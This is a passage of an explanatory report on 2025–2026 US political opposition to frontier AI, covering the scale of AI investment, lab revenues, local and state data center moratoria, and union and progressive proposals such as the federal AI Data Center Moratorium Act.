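# Political opposition to frontier AI development and the commercial incentives it works against

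## The money behind frontier AI and the ways politics can interfere

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of training them. A handful of companies do most of this work, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. In 2025 and 2026, several groups of Americans organized against it: homeowners near building sites, trade unions, artists, religious conservatives, parents, and researchers who think the technology could end in catastrophe. Some want to stop the work, others to slow it or attach conditions. They face an investment boom that Goldman Sachs puts at about $600 billion in the United States in 2026, roughly 2% of national output, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

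Most of that money goes into computers and the buildings that house them. A model is a very large collection of numbers, which computers adjust during training until the model predicts text, code or images well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialized chips. A frontier training run spreads one calculation across tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and companies pack the chips close together because they constantly exchange results. Inference can run in smaller clusters, but its cost grows with the number of users and questions.

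These chips run in buildings called data centers. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), estimates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 Nvidia chips on more than 200 megawatts by December 2025. The paper describes a site half that size as large but below the scale of frontier training. Few companies can build many such sites. The biggest builders, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, are known as hyperscalers. They use some of the capacity themselves and rent much of the rest to other companies, including Anthropic.

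### What the companies spend and what they earn

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) compiled the hyperscalers' own forecasts for 2026. As of the end of October, these were about $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta. The total was $720–740 billion, up from a little over $640 billion in the January forecasts. Microsoft had just cut its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect considerably more spending in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely that year.

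The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter by Fitzgerald's count, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of that went to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the $79 billion the company spent that quarter.

The revenue of the two leading specialist laboratories is harder to establish. Before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, Anthropic had to file its accounts with US regulators. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) both draw on that filing. OpenAI is private and does not publish full accounts. Most of its figures come from unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue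 Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which reprints a Wall Street Journal article.

| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, July–September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Anthropic's filing, via The Tech Portal |
| Anthropic operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | Anthropic's filing, via The Tech Portal |
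| Anthropic annualized revenue, October 31 | $81 billion | Anthropic's filing, via Khaleej Times |
| OpenAI revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | An unnamed person, via The Straits Times |
| OpenAI operating loss, same quarter | $10.9 billion | An unnamed source, via PYMNTS |
| OpenAI annualized revenue, end of September | close to $50 billion | OpenAI's finance chief in an interview, via Hindustan Times |
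| OpenAI annualized revenue, end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed people, via Hindustan Times |

Annualized revenue, or the "run rate", deserves some caution. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that a company typically takes its revenue for a quarter, a month or even a day and projects it over a year. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its run rate. The two laboratories have also calculated revenue differently, so the table supports only a rough comparison. In late September one press report put OpenAI's run rate near $70 billion. According to later reporting in Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*, the rate was nearing $50 billion in September, and OpenAI expected it to reach $70 billion by the end of the year.

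Anthropic's revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Still, the four hyperscalers spent nearly eight times as much in the third quarter as the two laboratories earned. That ratio overstates the gap between spending and income, since hyperscalers also earn money from other cloud customers and their own products, but spending on this scale also relies on expected future sales.

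### Why they build ahead of revenue

Companies spend heavily on frontier AI partly because the expected value of leading is high. If a company gives itself a one-in-ten chance of dominating a $10 trillion market, that chance has an expected value of $1 trillion, so spending $200 billion on it can look sensible even though the company will probably fail. Peter Singlehurst of Baillie Gifford, which put roughly $1.5 billion into Anthropic before its public sale, told reporters that "the vast amount of value will accrue to whoever is at the frontier". Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how a lead might reinforce itself. More compute allows more training and research, which yields a stronger model. That model brings in customers and revenue, and gives the company's researchers better tools for making the next one.

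The events of 2026 cast some doubt on this theory, which investors have backed. Anthropic pulled ahead in coding tools, then its growth slowed in the third quarter while OpenAI's sped up. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2, got a cool reception, and its sales stalled within two months. In a Capgemini study cited by Khaleej Times, 59% of executives at large companies planned to make more use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as AI bills exceeded their budgets. If a lead lasts only a few months, it is worth less than Singlehurst's thesis requires, unless the leader's models speed up its own research enough to keep rivals behind permanently.

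Anthropic appears to be betting on that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the share-sale filing, finds that the company claims it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. He also finds that Anthropic won't slow down alone, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on the whole industry to slow down. Such a filing is meant partly to sell shares and partly to protect the company legally, so it is imperfect evidence of what managers believe. But the position is coherent. A company might prefer that everyone go slower and still refuse to slow down alone, because its customers would leave and its rivals would carry on. Fear of falling behind is therefore strongest when pressure falls on a single company, and a rule that binds every competitor harms each of them much less.

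Meta is richer but shows the same fear. In October it launched a sale of about $35 billion in ordinary and convertible preferred shares, with up to $60 billion more planned, to pay for data centers and compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026) reports, citing Reuters.

Frontier AI companies have also committed to large future payments. Anthropic has signed contracts to buy or lease about $895 billion worth of goods and services, almost entirely computing capacity and the facilities behind it, and must pay $69.8 billion of that within a year, according to The Tech Portal's report on the filing. OpenAI has committed to around $750 billion by the end of the decade, according to the Wall Street Journal, which doesn't give a source for the number. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot cancel many portions of its agreements,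 or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Once a company has to pay for chips regardless, leaving them idle saves almost nothing. Suppliers have a stake too. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon.

Investors also expect growth, and laboratories publicize their run rates partly to justify their spending and valuations. When growth falters, money gets harder to raise. OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round in December, Forlini reports, after cutting both the amount and its target valuation. The hyperscalers have faced some of the same pressure. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after publishing their results, according to Finance.ua's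 *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. The need to justify past spending therefore pushes companies to keep building until shareholders lose confidence in the investment.

### Who organizes, and why a data center is different

Companies with this much at stake usually do well in politics. The standard explanation, from the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), is that small groups with large stakes organize more easily than large groups with small ones, even when the total stakes are equal. If a law takes one dollar from each of 100 million people and gives $10 million to each of ten firms, each firm will happily hire a lobbyist. No citizen will spend an evening fighting over a dollar, especially when she would keep it anyway if others won the fight without her.

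The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few people or on many, a scheme best known from *The Politics of Regulation* (1980). When a few benefit and many bear the costs, as with a state tax break for data centers, an industry tends to get its way quietly. Wilson called this client politics. When many benefit and a few bear the costs, the few resist, and the policy needs a campaigner or an ambitious politician to rouse everyone else. Safety rules for frontier models belong in this category, since a handful of laboratories would bear the cost and the benefit would be spread over the whole public. When costs and benefits both fall on small groups with much at stake, two organized groups fight over the policy. When both are widely spread, the outcome depends on public opinion.

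The campaign money looks much as Olson would predict. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates), started with $140 million from AI investors and executives, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). On the other side, rank-and-file employees of AI companies run the Guardrails Alliance on small donations.

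Data centers are an exception to this pattern. A data center serves users all over the world and its profits go to shareholders, while one town bears the noise, water use, traffic and loss of farmland. The affected residents are few, they have a lot to lose, and many of them already know each other. They can also raise their objections at council meetings. Olson's reasoning normally explains the industry's advantage, but here it also explains why opponents find it easier to organize. The company is still a small group with large stakes, so both sides of the dispute are organized.

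The reversal is incomplete, because higher electricity rates can spread beyond the town to every ratepayer on the system, and some of the benefits, chiefly tax revenue and construction work, stay local. Companies have noticed that they can enlarge those local benefits. Axios describes a $1 billion Meta fund for teachers, police and fire departments in communities where the company owns or plans data centers, an attempt to bring gains to the places that already bear the burdens.

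Data centers also give people a way to express broader worries about AI. Someone who fears for her job can object to a data center at a public hearing, but has no obvious equivalent for objecting to a language model. The Brookings commentary treats the sites as a proxy for public anxiety about AI, which would help explain why local opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects in the first three months of 2026. The commentary offers little evidence on how many of those opponents were concerned about water and how many about jobs.

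### Where politics can act on a company

Opponents can put pressure on an AI company at seven points.

- Permission to build: a town council, county board or state agency can refuse a permit, delay it or attach conditions.
- Power supply: utilities and their regulators decide when a site gets a grid connection and on what terms.
- Cost: a legislature can withdraw tax breaks or add a tax, such as the excise tax on data centers that Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).
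- Access to customers: a government can stop buying a company's models, forbid certain sales or demand to see a model before its release.
- Legal liability: courts can make a company pay for harm, and Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, lists billions in settlements beside AI spending among the strains on Meta's profit.
- Finance: politicians can change what investors stand to earn, as Senator Bernie Sanders would with a public fund that took half the share capital of big AI companies.
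- Staff: employees can quit, refuse work or campaign against their employers' politics.

Political interference has much more effect at some of these points than at others. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a year's delay costs an American data center more than a doubling of its electricity price would, which suggests that permits and grid connections matter more than taxes. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, doesn't count regulation as a hurdle for Anthropic "per se" and names compute and energy as the biggest hurdles, though both depend on somebody's permission.

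Pressure on one part of the AI business can also spread to others. Anthropic warned in its filing that its suppliers rely on outside financing, and that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if lenders pulled back. Axios describes a longer chain of events that Republicans and AI executives fear: voters revolt, politicians restrict building, compute runs short, and investors start to doubt the whole enterprise. Politicians had begun to act by the autumn of 2026, but the later steps were still mostly a forecast, since the hyperscalers' spending plans were much higher in October than in January.

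### What opponents are against

"Opposition to AI" covers at least four objections, and most opponents hold only some of them. A person may object to building frontier AI at all, because she thinks more capable models are dangerous wherever they run. She may object to a particular site, such as a data center planned near her home, or to a particular use, such as a chatbot that befriends children or a program that clones an actor's voice. Or she may object to a company because it is too rich, too powerful or too close to a politician she dislikes. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have both attacked the concentration of power in a few technology firms, but a person can share that concern and still want smaller firms to build more AI.

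The objections differ in what would settle them. Moving a data center to the next county may satisfy its neighbors, but it does nothing for people who fear the model itself. A ban on cloned voices may satisfy actors without restricting model training. Breaking up a company could even speed up frontier development if the resulting companies raced each other. Amodei fits none of the usual camps, because he runs a company that trains frontier models but wants the industry to train them more slowly.

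Coalitions form easily across these lines, because a resident and a safety campaigner can both vote for a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building. A developer can easily split such a coalition by offering the resident a better deal.

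## Residents and local governments against data centers

In August 2026, 60% of American adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable with a new data center in their area, according to Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026). Half thought data centers were mostly bad for home energy costs, up from 38% in January, and 54% thought they were mostly bad for the environment. Far fewer called them bad for local jobs (24%) or local tax revenue (21%), and about as many called them good for each. People who lived near a data center held similar views to those who didn't, which suggests that many people formed their views more from news and argument than from experience.

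### The complaints and the evidence for them

A data center can raise other people's electricity bills in two ways. Its demand can push up the wholesale price that utilities pay for power. The local utility may also build lines and power plants to serve it, then spread the cost over all the households and businesses it serves.

The clearest figure covers PJM, the grid operator for the Mid-Atlantic. Tran (2026), in *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*, cites its independent monitor, which attributed $9.3 billion of one year's price increases, or 70% of the total, to demand from data centers. She divides that sum among 26–28 million households to get $300–400 each per year. This is too high, because shops, offices and factories pay for power too. If households paid 40% of the sum, roughly their share of American electricity use, the average would be about $140 a year. Some analysts also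 dispute the cause. They say the spike reflected PJM's forecasts of supply and demand, which have been wrong before, and that the market's design worsened the effect on bills.

According to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*, a Cornell University study in the journal *Nature Energy* examined four major grids between 2020 and 2025, along with data on 4,000 existing and proposed data centers. The researchers found that data centers raised wholesale prices unevenly, most of all where the grid was already stretched, and that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost. The complaint about bills therefore has good support in some regions, but much less as a claim about every town with a data center. Some of the figures in circulation are also unreliable. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth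 $68 billion* (2026) repeats, without evidence, a claim that one Virginia data center raised residents' bills by 76%.

Water is a more local concern. Data centers as a whole use much less of it than farming does, Tran notes, but two-thirds of those built or proposed since 2022 are in places already short of water. A Denver council member estimated that a project by the developer CoreSite could use 300 million gallons a year, raising the water system's total usage by 0.5%. In Newton County, Georgia, by contrast, a Meta facility uses 10% of the county's supply, according to ITPro's *A handful of bad actors have done real damage here*. Residents near that site reported that their wells ran dry or became contaminated soon after construction began. The timing gives them reason to suspect the construction, but doesn't establish that it was the cause.

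The evidence on noise is thinner. After studying data centers for months, a city commission in Fort Worth, Texas, recommended noise limits but also asked for a pilot study of low-frequency noise. Air pollution depends on what supplies the electricity. Many sites keep diesel generators for blackouts, and some developers install gas turbines, which emit nitrogen oxides. In Denver, CoreSite's generators were a large part of the dispute because the neighborhood beside them already had poor air quality.

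A data center built on a farm takes the farm out of use, and how much a town should give up to keep its fields is a question of values. Pew Research Center found that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas and 39% are in counties that don't have one yet. In Saline, Michigan, residents rallied against a $7 billion project on farmland, saying the electric utility was rushing it through (Ruddock, 2025, *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium*).

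Data centers are supposed to compensate local residents with tax revenue and jobs. The revenue can be large, but Tran finds that tax breaks often cancel part or all of it, on terms the public can't easily see. Data centers also create few permanent jobs once construction ends. Both complaints are generally sound, though a county that grants no tax break and taxes the equipment may still do well.

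The complaint about secrecy is the best documented. Companies asked local officials and utilities to sign nondisclosure agreements covering water use, power demand and location. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city, county and utility officials discussed a large data center for more than a year before residents found out from public records. Amazon says it no longer uses such agreements with government agencies, though Matt Garman, chief executive of its cloud division, disputes most of the complaints about bills, water and pollution, according to TechRadar's *AWS says 100 proposed AI data center bans will cause damage*.

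### What a town can refuse

Opponents usually start with zoning. A town's zoning map sets out what an owner may build on each parcel. If the map already allows a data center, officials can do little more than check the plans. If it doesn't, the developer needs the council to rezone the land or a board to grant a special-use permit, and residents normally get a hearing before the vote. Developers usually need one of these approvals to build on farmland. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026), citing an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that a Google campus in Michigan avoided this process because it sits on industrial land already zoned for data processing.

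Under a moratorium, a council stops accepting or deciding applications for a set period, usually to write rules it doesn't yet have. Denverite's *Data center moratorium gets unanimous approval in Denver* (2026) reports that the city's moratorium, which the council passed unanimously in May 2026, lasts a year and exempts projects that already have permits. Such exemptions are typical. A developer who has begun construction or obtained zoning often has vested rights, meaning that the government can't later change the rules for that project. In North Carolina, where more than 30 local governments have declared pauses, even a complete application may be enough to protect a project, according to Carolina Journal.

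Geography limits moratoria too. The moratorium in Brownsville, Texas, doesn't apply to the data center SpaceX plans there, because the city removed the site from its boundaries. Many of the places that pass moratoria also lack the power lines and water that a large site needs, and no developer would have chosen them. But moratoria can delay projects, and a council gains most by acting before anyone applies. A township in Pennsylvania adopted its pause before the developer NorthPoint had filed for a special exception, and pushed local approval into the following year. Boise, Idaho, imposed its moratorium in November 2026 with no application for a very large data center on file. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026), a newsletter on political risks to data center projects, lists several more moratoria, including one in Independence County, Arkansas, that runs through 2031.

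Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that governments must use the time a moratorium gives them to gather data and bring companies and residents together. DeKalb County, Indiana, let its six-month moratorium expire in October. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own to June 2027 because officials wanted more time to assess possible rules.

Governments can also deny data centers tax breaks. Denver's council rejected tax credits for the CoreSite project, although it didn't try to stop construction. North Carolina's legislature repealed a sales tax exemption on the electricity that data centers use, and expects the change to raise $21.4 million in its first year. Unlike a moratorium, a repeal like this affects existing data centers, but it doesn't stop companies that can afford the tax.

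State utility commissions usually make the decisions about electricity, including approving rates and large supply plans. In October, Indiana's commission approved a $737.3 million plan to supply a 390-megawatt Google data center. The companies said Google would cover all the costs, while critics feared that other customers would pay for $74 million in transmission upgrades, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026). State regulators can also block infrastructure. In New Mexico they blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve a site called Project Jupiter, and Oracle then gave formal notice that events outside its control might delay or cancel the project, according to The Week's *Data centers*.

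Residents who lose these votes can sue. Courts generally ask whether officials followed the proper procedure, so the winning argument may have little to do with water or noise. In Fauquier County, Virginia, a residents' group sued over an Amazon project, arguing that the zoning change that allowed it lacked the statement of public purpose that state law requires.

Residents can also vote out officials who approve data centers, either at the next election or, where state law allows it, through a recall. In 2024, voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out council members after the town approved Amazon's plan. A year later, Democrats campaigning largely on utility costs won two seats on Georgia's utility commission from Republicans. Fortune (2025) cautioned after the 2025 elections that no exit polls had yet shown whether people voted with data centers in mind. Officials may become more wary of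 approving them anyway, since a council member in a small town can lose her seat over a few hundred votes.

### Ballot measures

In many places residents can bypass the council by petitioning for an initiative, which puts a new rule to voters, or for a referendum on something the council has already passed. A council can also refer a question to voters itself. In April 2026, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted to require the public's consent before the city creates any large tax district that uses future property taxes to pay for development. The measure passed with 66%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. It lets voters block this kind of subsidy for data centers, though it doesn't mention them. Monterey Park, California, went further in June by voting on a permanent ban on data centers. Early results pointed to an easy win, according to Baustin's *California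 city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers* (2026).

Getting a referendum onto the ballot is often the hard part. The town clerk in Marana, Arizona, rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's ordinance on tax incentives wasn't subject to a referendum. Opponents in Frederick County, Maryland, were more successful: they needed 15,611 valid signatures and collected 21,029.

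When voters decide on data centers, the industry almost always loses. Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, counted 47 local measures that voters had decided by November 4, and 46 of the results favored tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Those 46 include votes to reject proposals that would have encouraged building. The only place that approved data centers in November was a small town in North Dakota (Javaid, 2026, *From data centers to abortion*). Pew Research Center's figure of at least 38 jurisdictions is lower partly because it covers only the midterm elections, and because it counts places, some of which may have voted on several measures.

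The country is less one-sided than the score of 46 to 1 suggests. Most of these measures came up where opponents had already organized or a project had angered people, and towns content with their data centers had no reason to hold a vote. The measures also differ, and a voter who wants a public hearing before each approval may not want a ban. Even so, the results include places in Kansas and Maine as well as New Jersey and Illinois, and a company that expects to win a local vote on its project has little recent evidence to support that expectation.

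### Aurora, Colorado

Aurora, next to Denver, has Colorado's largest data center. In 2026 the developer Vantage was planning a bigger one there, called Trident, which would have covered 108 acres across the street from homes and drawn 500 megawatts. The project stood to receive up to $39 million in city tax rebates, according to OutFront Magazine (2026).

In August, Aurora council member Amy Wiles proposed a six-month moratorium on data centers. The council rejected it by 6 to 5, with Mayor Mike Coffman casting the deciding vote, and told city staff to draft development standards within 35 days. Those standards could cover water and zoning. Denver7's *Aurora city council rejects six-month data center ban* explains that the state's utilities commission and the utility Xcel Energy, not the city, had authority over Trident's effect on the power supply.

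Then Coffman visited the site and changed his mind. He told reporters he didn't want more applications to come in under rules he now considered inadequate. In October he backed an indefinite pause, but the council had already rejected a moratorium, so its rules required seven votes to reopen the subject. Denver7's *Aurora City Council halts effort to reconsider a data center moratorium* reports that the motion got six votes and residents booed. Some of them had formed a nonprofit, Join Unite, to fight Trident.

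Vantage offered to consider sites farther from homes if the council held off on new requirements for 90 days, according to CBS News' *Aurora City Council to vote on data center moratorium following community pushback*. Coffman refused, although his legal position was weak because Aurora had already approved Trident and a moratorium could not affect it. But on November 23, as residents filled the council chamber, the city attorney announced that Vantage had abandoned the site.

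The council then voted unanimously to stop reviewing new data center applications for land west and south of the junction of Interstate 70 and Powhaton Road, an area that covers much of the city. The moratorium lasts until September 30, 2027, or until the city adopts full regulations, whichever comes first. Undeveloped land farther east stays open to data centers, so the council was choosing where they should go as well as giving itself time to write the regulations.

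Days later, the neighbors learned that Microsoft wanted to build a data center of about 385,000 square feet on land it owned in the same part of the city. City documents show that Microsoft first applied in October and revised its plans on November 20, according to CBS News' *Aurora's plan to have no new data centers in the Colorado city* (2026). Some accounts instead say it applied only hours before the vote. The city began its formal review on November 23, hours before the council acted, so the project may escape the pause.

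The moratorium played no direct part in removing Trident and may not stop Microsoft either. Council members credited residents with Vantage's withdrawal. The company's reasons are unclear, but its earlier offer to consider other sites suggests that the protests had some effect. Aurora's residents seem to have achieved more by making a project unpleasant to pursue than through any legal power. A company with a less exposed site, or more patience, might have stayed. Tara Miller of Join Unite, however, asked the state to step in, saying that fighting "plot of land by plot of land" wasn't working.

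### How many moratoria there are

Local governments passed very few moratoria in any month before 2026. Davis and Olson (2026) report in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* that the number jumped from 8 in June 2025 to 173 in June 2026. Aton (2026) found in *Coming to a county near you* that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. Councils were still adding more in December, when Denton, Texas, approved a 90-day pause.

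Sources disagree on the total number of US data center bans. Besides the SemiAnalysis audit, counts appear in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026), Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide*, and *Data Centers Are Controversial, But It's Not Stopping Construction* (Goreham, 2026), a guest post sympathetic to the industry.

| Total | What the tracker counts | Source |
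|---|---|---|
| More than 300 | Temporary and permanent bans since 2023, as of late June 2026 | Chang |
| 249 | Moratoria that communities adopted from January to July 2026 | Goreham |
| More than 500 | Bans nationwide, as of August 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| More than 400 | Local measures across 17 states, as of September 2026 | SemiAnalysis, via Tom's Hardware |

These figures can't all be counts of the same thing. If councils passed 173 moratoria in June alone, for example, Goreham's figure leaves only 76 for the other six months from January to July.

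Trackers' totals can differ because they count different kinds of restrictions. Indiana University's tracker listed 50 Indiana counties with restrictions in October, up from about 30 in July. Of these, 32 had passed moratoria, 14 had adopted ordinances regulating data centers, and 4 didn't permit them at all. A tracker that counts only moratoria would list 32 counties, and one that also counts bans would list 36. The 14 ordinances are harder to classify because an ordinance can set conditions under which a company may build.

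Trackers also differ on whether to count measures that haven't passed. The campaign group Food & Water Watch found at least 26 resolutions, moratoria or bans in California between June and October, but La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* shows that this count includes proposals. Trackers must also decide whether to drop DeKalb's expired pause and whether to count Edmond's extension as a second moratorium. The total rises sharply in 2026 under any of these definitions, but it is a much weaker guide to the effect on construction. Michigan has 45 moratoria, and SemiAnalysis found that they affect almost none of the capacity planned there. Data Center Watch valued the projects that opponents blocked or delayed nationwide in the second quarter at $68 billion.

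### Maine, New York and Texas

Maine came close to having the first statewide moratorium. In April 2026 its legislature passed a bill to stop new data centers while the state assessed their effects. Sachs, the bill's sponsor, said she wanted developers to have certainty that the rules wouldn't "shift halfway through". The industry's trade group, the Data Center Coalition, objected that a statewide halt would also bind towns that wanted the business, according to Axios' *The best and worst states for AI data centers* (2026). Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill days after it passed.

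In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on certain state environmental permits for data centers able to draw 50 megawatts or more, while regulators write environmental standards. Projects that already have the permits they need are unaffected. SemiAnalysis estimates that the order delays about 0.8 gigawatts of capacity, a little more than half the amount it attributes to all the local moratoria combined.

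The legislature had gone further in June by passing a one-year moratorium on new large data centers themselves, but Hochul issued her order without signing that bill. In Savage Minds' *Data Centres Are Everywhere*, Thomas Meyer of Food & Water Watch calls the bill "a bit stronger" and says his group is still pressing her to sign it. One difference is that Hochul can withdraw her order at any time, whereas only the legislature could repeal the law early.

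Texas is the surprising case, because it had courted data centers and has more of them planned than any state except Virginia. In August, Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, paused new connections to the grid, ordered an audit of the projects waiting for them, and told the state's environmental agency to issue no permits for data centers. The law firm Bracewell reads the permit freeze as covering every data center project, including those that haven't applied to connect to the main Texas grid, and expects it to last until the grid operator finishes its review in mid-December. Like the other pauses, the freeze doesn't affect projects that already have all their permits. The order is broader than New York's but will probably be much shorter. Abbott tied it to a review of the grid, while Hochul's order is meant to produce new environmental standards.

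Other states followed with their own measures. An energy consultant told ITPro that the governors of Oregon, Connecticut and New Hampshire each paused or refused data centers within seven days in September. North Carolina's House considered a two-year halt on permits for data centers of 100 megawatts or more, but the proposal never got out of committee. In Congress, a bill for a national moratorium had not reached a vote.

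## Unions, creative workers and the economic left

The bill for a national moratorium on AI data centers comes from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat. Their case is partly about electricity bills and pollution, but mostly about who profits from AI and who gets to make decisions about it. When Sanders announced the bill in March 2026, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy, according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

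### Who gains and who decides

Suppose a company employs ten customer service agents at $50,000 each, and a $100,000 subscription to an AI model lets it manage with five. The company saves $250,000 in wages. It pays $100,000 of that to the AI company and keeps the remaining $150,000 unless competition forces it to cut prices. The five agents who lost their jobs look for new work, probably at lower pay, because other employers have bought the same subscription. The richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most of the extra profit goes to people who were already well off.

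Economists usually reply that lower costs let companies cut prices, expand and hire people for new tasks, and that wages have risen over the long run as machines took over old work. A critic can accept all of this and still object that cheaper customer service doesn't compensate the five agents who lost their jobs unless the government taxes the winners and pays the losers, which it has no obligation to do. The agents also had no part in the laboratory's decision to build the model or their employer's decision to buy it. The five who kept their jobs are also in a weaker bargaining position, since the employer can respond to a request for higher pay by buying more AI.

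Another reason for urgency is that much of workers' political power comes from their ability to stop work. If AI could do most jobs, a strike would cost employers little, so workers would need to secure their share before then. Unlike the rest of the argument, this point depends on AI becoming far more capable.

The argument is a more direct case for sharing the gains than for a halt to building. A halt could serve as leverage if the companies had to accept terms before resuming, as they would under Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill.

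### Taxes, jobs programs and a ban

In August 2026, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a bill to tax the tokens that large AI companies process. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that a model reads and writes. The tax would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Common Dreams reports that Casar based the plan on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans.

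A token tax raises money in proportion to how much people use AI, whether or not that use eliminates anyone's job. A nurse using AI to translate instructions for a patient would pay the same tax per token as a company replacing its clerks. The tax is also hard to reconcile with a moratorium, because a jobs program funded by it depends on people continuing to use AI.

Casar has also urged Democrats to refuse campaign support from the industry's lobbyists. He and Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes the new federal department they envision. Sanders's proposed public fund to hold shares in AI companies is the most far-reaching proposal on ownership.

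Unions mostly ask for more control over how employers use AI. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published an agenda calling for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, worker-centered training and copyright protection, none of which would stop construction. In California, unions criticized Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order on AI, saying that studying the effects on workers wasn't enough. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the state's union federation, preferred a jobs plan from Representative Ro Khanna, which she called "way more developed and worker- and job-centered", according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026).

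### The federal moratorium bill

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. The ban would start on the day the bill became law and would have no end date.

The bill defines an AI data center broadly. A site counts if its owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts, whatever its computers are used for, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or very high-power server racks, so a large scientific supercomputer could qualify. OpenAI's Abilene site was running on ten times that threshold by the end of 2025.

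Most local moratoria spare projects that already have permits. This one would not, since construction could neither "commence or proceed". It would end only after Congress had passed one or more laws ensuring that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release;
- government policies prevent job losses due to AI, and the public shares in the wealth that AI companies generate;
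- new or upgraded data centers don't raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment;
- affected communities can approve or reject each data center;
- data centers get no government subsidies and create union jobs, with prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium, so a company couldn't exempt itself by building a cleaner data center or paying its full electricity costs. Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet, especially preventing job losses. Congress could always repeal the moratorium without meeting them. But while companies can now keep building if Congress does nothing, under the bill they would have to wait for Congress to act.

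Under the bill, companies could still train models in their existing data centers. How much the bill would slow them depends partly on whether replacing old chips with new ones counts as "upgrading", which the bill doesn't define. If it does, existing sites would soon fall behind. The bill also bans exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so the ban would cover most of the world and make it harder for companies to build abroad.

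The bill is weaker on enforcement. The Secretary of Energy could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance, but the bill sets no fine for breaking the moratorium.

### Where the bill stands

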